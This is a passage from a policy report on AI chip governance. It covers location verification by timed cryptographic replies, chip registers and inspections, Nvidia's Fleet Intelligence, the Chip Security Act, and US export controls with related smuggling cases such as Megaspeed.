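| Record the serial number at packaging | Chip designer and packaging company | A factory stays outside the scheme or hides some of its output |
| Log each sale | Seller and buyer; customs authorities for exports | Forged papers, shell companies, unreported resale |
| Record installation | Data center operator | The operator lists chips it never installed, or moves them later |
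| Re-check location | Inspectors, or whoever runs the checking system | Dummy chips, copied keys, chips that are switched off |
| Retire broken chips | Operator and repair company | The operator reports working chips as scrap |

The first entry should be the most reliable, because an inspector could compare the few packaging companies' reported output with the amount of memory they bought. Sales are harder to follow because Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip through this network. A foreign reseller can break US law by passing on a chip, but BIS may be unable to see its records without help from the local government. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control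 battleground* describes shell companies that import chips legally, send them on to China and then disappear.

BIS's existing records would not help much in checking installations either. They list cumulative shipments to a customer, which may differ from what is at a given site today. Avellar and Grunewald note that US recordkeeping rules do not generally require inventory logs. Only operators with a special BIS authorization for data centers have to keep them and report twice a year.

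An operator could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that the center replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would scrap about 450 annually. If it reported 1,000, the other 550 might be running somewhere else. In under two months, 550 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would ban. A high number would not prove cheating, since failure rates vary, but the register could keep counting each chip as active until inspectors had received it or seen it destroyed.

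Chips sold before the register began would also need entries, and some of them have no known owner.

### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

A satellite navigation receiver can find its position to within a few meters, but it needs a clear signal, which a data center's walls and equipment often block. It is also easy to fool. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who built a device that fakes GPS signals for about $200. The report instead favors measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

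1. A trusted server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret stored inside the chip, and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature against a matching public key in the register. It also notes how long the round trip took.
4. The landmark converts this time into a maximum distance. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

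Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The message has to cover the distance twice, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km. The real distance will be shorter, because the chip needs time to compute its signature and cables rarely run straight.

For example, an owner might have registered a chip in Seoul, about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao. The reply would have to reach a landmark in Seoul in less than 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. A determined cheat could use radio, which travels at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious verifier would require a reply within 4 milliseconds. But in informal experiments with real network data, IAPS found that honest devices may often fail this stricter test, perhaps more than half the time.

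An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that something holding the chip's key is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip could be in Qingdao or a few streets away on a congested line. A treaty would therefore have to make the owner responsible for producing a fast reply and treat repeated failure as a reason to inspect.

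Delays on ordinary networks can make the bound much too wide to be useful. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 km through several European cities, although the direct distance is only 7,500 km. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier research that found about 5 milliseconds of extra delay near the edges of the network. Adding that much to a round trip would increase the circle's radius by 500 km.

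Verifiers could subtract the usual delay to get a tighter estimate. But an owner could then lease dark fiber (spare cable that carries no public traffic) and respond faster than expected by avoiding congestion and detours. Placing more landmarks near data centers is safer because it shortens the distance the signal travels. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chip software. These estimates come from IAPS, which supports the idea, but even several times as much would be small compared with the value of the chips.

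### Everything depends on the key

If an owner copied a chip's private key onto a computer in Seoul, that computer could answer every challenge on time while the chip worked in Qingdao. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to Qingdao and wait for the answer, which would make its reply late.

Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A well-equipped laboratory might extract a key with a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip's circuits, or with a laser microscope. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with thousands of chips would have to repeat the work for each one. A government could probably afford to do that if it wanted a secret training cluster badly enough. An attacker could also hack a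 landmark server and falsify its measurements.

IAPS expects timed replies to deter most smugglers. For treaty verification against a state that will spend heavily and does not mind being caught, it calls for the much higher standard of provably secure hardware or software.

Putting the key inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes, would make the identity check harder to cheat. Another option is to replace the key with a fingerprint based on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Tee and Happel wrote a program in which different parts of a chip race to update a counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. A new random seed changes the race each time, so an owner can't reuse an old answer.

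Tee and Happel tested the fingerprinting method on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. They identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run, and every time when they used the better of two. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is very long for a timing check. A variation of only 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, could hide a move of up to 2,900 km. They also haven't established whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature, or whether an owner could simulate a chip quickly enough to pass the server's check.

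### Tests on real chips

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version of the key-based method for the H100, but give no figure for its accuracy. Transformer reported that the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. A verifier might therefore not have to build a network from scratch.

The best accuracy figures come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a preprint that tested rented chips without using Nvidia's keys. They measured delays to a machine with a Blackwell B200, a recent Nvidia chip, from 169 internet probes around the world, and discarded one probe that reported a physically impossible time. Using the rest, they placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds,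 so the machine could be at most 79 km from that probe.

Accuracy fell when probes were farther away. The same method placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site. In another test, which timed messages to 30 landmarks, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the measurements were too imprecise to tell the claimed site in Sofia from Reykjavik. A treaty body with landmarks only in capital cities might get similarly poor results for a data center in a remote desert.

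These tests involved a handful of machines whose operators were not trying to cheat. In the B200 test, the timed reply came from the machine's network port rather than the chip, so it located the server that answered. The researchers took a separate fingerprint of the chip and argue that the combination would expose a stand-in, but they did not test it against one. They also acknowledge that an owner could cut the power or refuse to run the program.

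Researchers disagree about how soon the method could be ready for wide use. Avellar and Grunewald include it among measures that would take about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it highly feasible but estimates it would take two to four years, and describes its precision as relatively low.

### Comparing timed replies with inspections

An on-site inspector starts with the operator's list of serial numbers and a map of its racks, then checks a random sample, which can be small. If 5 percent of the listed chips are missing, 60 randomly chosen serial numbers have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^60). To detect a 1 percent shortfall with the same confidence, the inspector needs about 300. These sample sizes are almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips and one with 100,000.

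| | Timed reply | On-site inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it confirms | Something holding the chip's key is within a certain distance | The chip is in a particular rack that day |
| Frequency | Daily or more often | Occasional |
| Access needed | A network connection | Entry to the building |
| What it misses | Chips in transit, in storage or switched off | Changes before and after the visit |
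| Main way to cheat | Copy the key or hack a landmark | Install dummies with false labels |

US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that people smuggling servers to China had fooled inspectors with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. They also alleged that one of the smugglers had posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check credentials, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment runs. Having a sample of powered-on chips sign a cryptographic challenge would be a stronger test, because a replica would not have the signing key.

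Inspectors can save on travel by working over live video, choosing which racks they want to see while staff carry the camera. AI-generated video makes this less reliable than a visit. Inspectors could also require the owner to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, for example to a US embassy, which would check and return them. The short deadline makes it harder to bring a chip back from abroad in time, though a courier might manage it by plane. China is unlikely to send its chips to a US embassy, so a treaty would need a neutral office.

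The methods work best together. Timed replies could cover every chip cheaply, and inspectors could use the results to decide where to go. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats network measurements as a complement to other evidence and insufficient on their own.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers software that can estimate where its chips are. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The data center operator installs a program on each server, and the program sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says this data includes power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and network faults. Customers can see their chips on a dashboard, grouped by site. The program cannot change a server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can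 check what it collects.

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from the delay in communication between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says this is about as accurate as looking up an IP address, which can be enough to identify a country. The software also uses keys that Nvidia built into each chip to check daily that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. This check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The software monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, without this check.

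How much Nvidia itself sees is less clear. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the company can see if its chips appear in a forbidden region. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

Jacobs thought the optional version would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia partly addressed this in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. By the end of the month, Nvidia had announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power from Nvidia chips) outside the United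 States. The tool is meant to help verify the chips' identity and location during BIS audits, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That coverage is still modest, since the company says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service. Infobae noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also plans physical checks at customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no disclosed penalties for failing to comply.

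### Why rival governments would need something else

Nvidia makes the chips, installs their keys, writes the monitoring software and runs the servers that check the results. This may be convenient for a customer who trusts Nvidia, but China would have to trust a company that must obey American law and that the US government could order to alter a record or keep one secret.

The US government also has reason to be cautious about Nvidia's checks, because the company earns money from the customers it checks. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, although Transformer pointed to charges in Singapore and chips on open sale in Shenzhen. Tom's Hardware reported that he later defended Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation over suspected diversion, by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Megaspeed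 denies wrongdoing, and Huang may be right, but outsiders cannot check Nvidia's count.

A register for a US-China agreement would also have to include chips made by Huawei, Google and anyone else. Each government would probably want to run its own landmarks, examine the software on the chips and watch manufacturers install the keys.

Neither government would want to give the other a full map of its data centers. They could keep their lists secret at first by exchanging a hash of each entry, a short code that would no longer match if someone changed the entry. Later, each side could pick entries at random for the other to reveal and prove. This would stop a government from quietly rewriting its list, but any chips it had left out from the start would stay hidden.

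### What the Chip Security Act would require

The *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the US House of Representatives in May 2025, would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced chips. The original text set these duties:

- Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a location-verification mechanism on covered chips before anyone exported them or transferred them abroad.
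- By the same deadline, it would have to make license holders report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering.
- Within a year, it would have to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and to change how illegally acquired chips work. It could make suitable ones compulsory within the following two years.

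The bill also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a register of each exported chip's location and user. Such a register would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

Later drafts gave companies more time and more options. An August 2025 version extended the 180 days to a year. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, would have accepted regular on-site audits, or certification by an American company in continuous control of the chips, as alternatives to timed replies. If the final rules allow such alternatives, an exporter might comply without verifying any chip's location electronically.

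The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it had not yet become law.

### Industry's objections and China's suspicions

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked the House committee to reconsider tracking requirements they called "burdensome". They wanted a full review of technical feasibility first and warned that the rules could cost too much and still not achieve what they were meant to. Some critics also considered 180 days unrealistic, since major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

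Supporters reply that the change is mostly to software. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already in its processors. IAPS estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. The short deadline therefore looks possible for a basic system on recent chips, but much less so for one that could resist a foreign intelligence agency.

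The commercial objection is harder to answer. Foreign customers may not want chips that report their location to an American company, and some could turn to Huawei. In 2025 Huawei's chips were too far behind for many customers to switch, but more could do so as the chips improve. Supporters also hope that location checks will help sales. Their reasoning, which also appears in the bill, is that Washington could relax export rules for countries where it can confirm that chips stay put.

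In July 2025, two months after the bill appeared, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a system or control it. TechInformed reported that the regulator's concerns included tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied having any backdoors, and in December it wrote that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. Nvidia can defend its position on software because customers knowingly install Fleet Intelligence, and the software cannot turn off a chip.

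The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that software experts cited by Reuters said chips could verify their location without becoming less secure. A chip's signed reply to a random number contains nothing about the user's work and gives nobody control of the chip.

Still, Beijing has some reason to worry about what could come next. The Chip Security Act would order a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, and IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip unless it was confirmed to be in a permitted place. Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than location, including how heavily each chip is used.

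A treaty could limit what the chips disclose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that would contact a landmark without identifying itself, work out its own position and report only that it was in an allowed area. Chinese officials would still want proof that the chip did nothing else, but searching a finished processor with billions of transistors for a hidden circuit is extremely hard.

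## Using export controls to limit who gets AI chips

The United States can restrict where American AI chips go without China's consent. An export control is a national law that bans the transfer of listed goods abroad or requires a license for it, and the US government has applied one to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. A Chinese company that obtains a restricted chip may have broken American law, but neither the company nor its government has violated an agreement, because China has promised nothing under the control.

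These controls are the largest attempt so far to track AI chips across borders. BIS can demand a seller's records, blacklist a buyer and refer a case to prosecutors. A treaty body would probably have weaker powers, so its inspectors should expect at least as much trouble as BIS has had.

### From the performance test to the penalty

BIS first has to define which chips it restricts. It uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

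TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP. The formula therefore avoids the dispute over numerical precision that a limit in FLOP can cause. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for China, as do some slower chips with high performance for their area.

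The exporter then applies for a license. For years BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to send such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, and so does AMD's MI325X, but Nvidia's newer B200 is too fast, at about 36,000. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

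- shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the sale will not delay American orders;
- an independent US laboratory will test a sample from each shipment;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote users.

The laboratory confirms before export that the chips perform as the application describes. It learns nothing about where they are a month later.

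BIS relies on end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer before or after delivery. The host government has to allow the visit. In China, American officers can make these checks only by arrangement with the Ministry of Commerce, under a 2004 understanding. The visits are narrow in scope, but they show that China has sometimes let American officials check on American goods inside the country.

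American export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. A buyer in Thailand needs permission to re-export it to China and sometimes to transfer it to another Thai company. The controls also cover chips made in Taiwan, because their makers use American technology. Even for H200s, BIS still refuses by default to license re-exports to China or sales to Chinese-headquartered companies for sites outside China. A Chinese cloud company could therefore get a license for H200s in Shanghai but be refused one for the same chips in Singapore.

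Anyone who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose administrative fines of up to twice the value of the deal. A foreign company may be beyond the reach of American courts, so BIS can put it on the Entity List, a blacklist of organizations that need a license for American goods and usually don't get one.

### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

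| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | BIS changes the performance test and requires licenses for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing rule |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the worldwide rule |
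| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of H200 exports to China |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies, adds license requirements for five countries and formally repeals the worldwide rule |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) dates the first rule to 7 October 2022. That rule restricted a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which computed about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

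BIS dropped the connection test in 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the revised rule also required exporters to notify the government about certain chips just below the threshold. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits, and in April 2025 the government decided that exporting it required a license too. Any treaty that defines AI chips by a technical threshold will give designers the same incentive to stay just under it, so the treaty would need a quick way to amend the definition.

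The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) says it introduced controls on the weights of closed AI models and worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with most companies due to comply by 15 May. Close allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries would each have had an allowance of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, with ways to apply for more.

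Industry and several partner governments objected, and the Trump administration dropped the rule days before the deadline. The rule might have damaged relations with those partners, but it would have given BIS a record of where most large shipments of AI chips went, which is close to what a treaty's chip register would need.

The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed licenses to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

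### Why renting computing power escaped the rules

A company in Beijing can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia without any chip crossing a border. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover such rentals, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

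The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a license to supply chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a license even though the chips are already in place.

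"Large" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, and dividing 12 million by each chip's TPP of 15,800 gives about the same number. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to do a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft would ban training. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years. The limit therefore makes the largest runs impractical at any one site but allows runs that some treaty proposals would prohibit.

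According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data center or to several that are linked and share work. As described there, it does not add up what one customer rents at unconnected sites. A treaty limit on a developer's total compute would have to include all of those rentals, so it would require different records.

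BIS expects exporters to obtain records of how a data center checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data center refuses to provide this information, the exporter is presumed to know that the use is prohibited. This is a sensible way to treat missing evidence, and a treaty could also count an operator's refusal to answer against it without requiring proof of what the operator was hiding.

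The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products to show in an online shop. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat, but the exemption is hard to enforce because the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model. Customer records may show who rented the chips but not what the customer used them for.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. BIS's authority to require one is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought Congress needed to grant that authority. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House has passed the bill. Until Congress settles the matter, a data center would have a serious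 argument for challenging the new rule in court.

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert the chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed (monthly, according to Katten). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the United Arab Emirates faces a separate license requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

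### The leverage of American data center operators

Unlike customs officers, the company that runs a data center can see who pays for the chips and how heavily each customer uses them. It can also cut a customer off. If the company is American, the US government can often give it orders even when the data center is abroad.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often that is the case. They searched public sources for data center projects in 193 countries, excluding the United States, and found 775 in 123 of them. The projects represented $360 billion of existing and planned investment. Because few owners publish the number of chips, they used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

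| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of investment in projects reported as AI-related |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Companies from the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects but many of the most expensive ones. They account for 48 percent of total investment, or 75 percent if we exclude investment with no known operator. The 75 percent figure is a high estimate, because well-known American cloud companies are probably easier to identify than local ones.

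Data collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction, and some announced projects may never open. The researchers say that China discloses too little for the dataset to represent its industry. The count of zero Chinese AI projects is therefore not a credible estimate of what Chinese companies run.

The United States still appears to have considerable leverage outside China. Washington could order American operators to report large training runs or to confirm a customer's account of its computing. The host country might object, since it also has authority over the site, and other customers might move to a local provider. None of this would help with data centers in China run by Chinese companies, which an agreement with Beijing would most need to cover.

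### Estimates and prosecutions of smuggling

There is no official count of smuggled AI chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist used press reports of individual deals and other indirect evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Grunewald also co-wrote the proposal for a chip register, so he is not neutral about tracking, but the wide range fairly reflects how little anyone knows about the number of chips smuggled.

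That range makes a large practical difference. Ten thousand H100s would need about 290 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, whereas 140,000 working together could finish it in three weeks. A verifier who knew only that smuggling had occurred could not tell whether the smuggled chips would let China complete such a run in weeks or in most of a year.

In July 2025, the Financial Times used a different method, examining sales contracts and company filings and interviewing people involved in the trade. It concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. At around $60,000 each, that would be about 17,000 chips. The two estimates cover different periods, so they cannot confirm each other, but both suggest that smuggling has involved more than small, hand-carried shipments.

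Court cases provide firmer evidence about much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, though not the company itself, alleging that the three had helped send at least $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025.

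Adding up prosecutions would give a minimum estimate of smuggling, probably well below the true amount, because investigators find only some of the shipments and take years to bring a case. A rise in prosecutions would not prove that smuggling had increased, since the government may be looking harder.

In 2025, BIS had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and a single officer covered Southeast Asia. One person could not visit every large data center in Malaysia, let alone recheck them all. Host governments may help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

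### What is known about Megaspeed

The Megaspeed investigation shows how long BIS can take even when it already suspects a specific company. The Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore cloud company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to.

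*Megablacklisted* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost and a weak source for this claim, says American agents and Singaporean police also checked Megaspeed's premises in June 2025. Nobody has published what they found.

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 18 months after the request for records. These were the first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly complained about the delay.

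Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason for the listing, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Commerce does not say in the rule that any diversion took place, so the listing is not a finding of guilt. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, but the reports of the listing mention no charges. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it complies with US export controls. US officials also suspect a former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

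The public record shows that two departments are investigating Megaspeed, that Nvidia stopped selling to it and that BIS considers it a risk, but not that it sent chips to China. A government can restrict trade on the basis of risk alone, but a treaty partner accused on the same evidence would ask for proof.

### Nearly 900,000 approved chips and few deliveries

US law normally keeps export license applications confidential. On 19 November Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of applications to export AI chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million chips. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports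 to China* (Mathur, 2026).

The approvals covered December 2025 to May 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the total. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The committee also says some of Nvidia's requests relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts", but does not name them in its statement.

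If China had received and connected all these chips, the chips could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in just over three days. But most appear never to have shipped. Mathur lists large orders for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Didi that the records mark as "not shipped". In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia now says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

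An analyst who counted the licenses as deliveries would have greatly overstated China's new computing power. The "not shipped" column was therefore the most useful part of Mast's disclosure for estimating what China has.

### Effects on Chinese AI and chip production

Chinese developers say the shortage of chips holds them back. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years. He said American laboratories could devote far more compute to research, while Chinese ones used most of theirs to meet customer demand. Alibaba would benefit from looser export controls, but Lin was also admitting a weakness, which makes his claim more believable.

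China's production of AI chips is growing but still small. In December 2025 Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, projected that Huawei's AI chips would supply about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He expected Huawei's output to grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's. McGuire supports strict controls, and the industry publishes little data on which to base a forecast. Still, Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines and have struggled to get enough high-bandwidth memory.

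Some Chinese developers can already train particular models without American chips. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei hardware. This shows that Huawei's chips work for training, but it doesn't show that China has enough of them, because an image generator is far less demanding to train than the largest language models.

It is harder to say how much of China's effort the controls caused. Beijing was subsidizing its chip industry well before October 2022, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was already making chips on a fairly advanced process that summer. The controls made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese manufacturers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. In 2026 Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H200, which partly explains why so few were delivered.

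Trade in less advanced products has continued. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from them in the region in the three months to October, and that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. Factories in China could use the machines they install now to produce chips for many years.

On this evidence, the controls have probably limited the computing power available in China and therefore the number of very large training runs there. They have not stopped Chinese developers from building capable models, and they have encouraged the growth of a supply of chips that American records do not cover.

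### Three bills in the defense package

Congress is close to writing stricter controls into law. Unnamed people told Eastland that the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act are due to become part of the annual defense bill, after the last committee chairman who needed to approve them did so on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed the package in early December, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

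| Bill | Main effect, as reported in December |
| --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restricts remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Limits sales of chipmaking equipment, first through talks with allies and then by applying American rules to their companies |

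As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would have required the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees 30 days before licensing certain sales, which Congress could then block, Kasanmascheff reports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed it 42–2 in January. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the White House later added the provisions on overseas data centers, although President Trump had not yet endorsed any of the three bills.

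Lawmakers softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted chipmaking machines in China, while the current version requires them to get American permission. A ban on servicing would have hurt Chinese chip output sooner than a ban on new sales, because these machines need regular maintenance.

### Do controls help or hinder an agreement?

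Supporters of controls argue that China will accept verification only in exchange for something it wants. In October 2022, alongside the new chip rules, BIS announced that it would start moving companies toward the Entity List if their government kept blocking end-use checks. China's Ministry of Commerce, which had been slow to arrange visits, then began to cooperate, and that December BIS removed more than 20 Chinese companies from a list of buyers it had been unable to verify. The threat to trade got American inspectors access, though their visits were limited.

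In another example, a truce in late 2025, the United States suspended a rule that extended the Entity List to companies' subsidiaries, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both governments therefore treat export controls as something to bargain with, but this deal was about access to goods and did nothing for AI safety.

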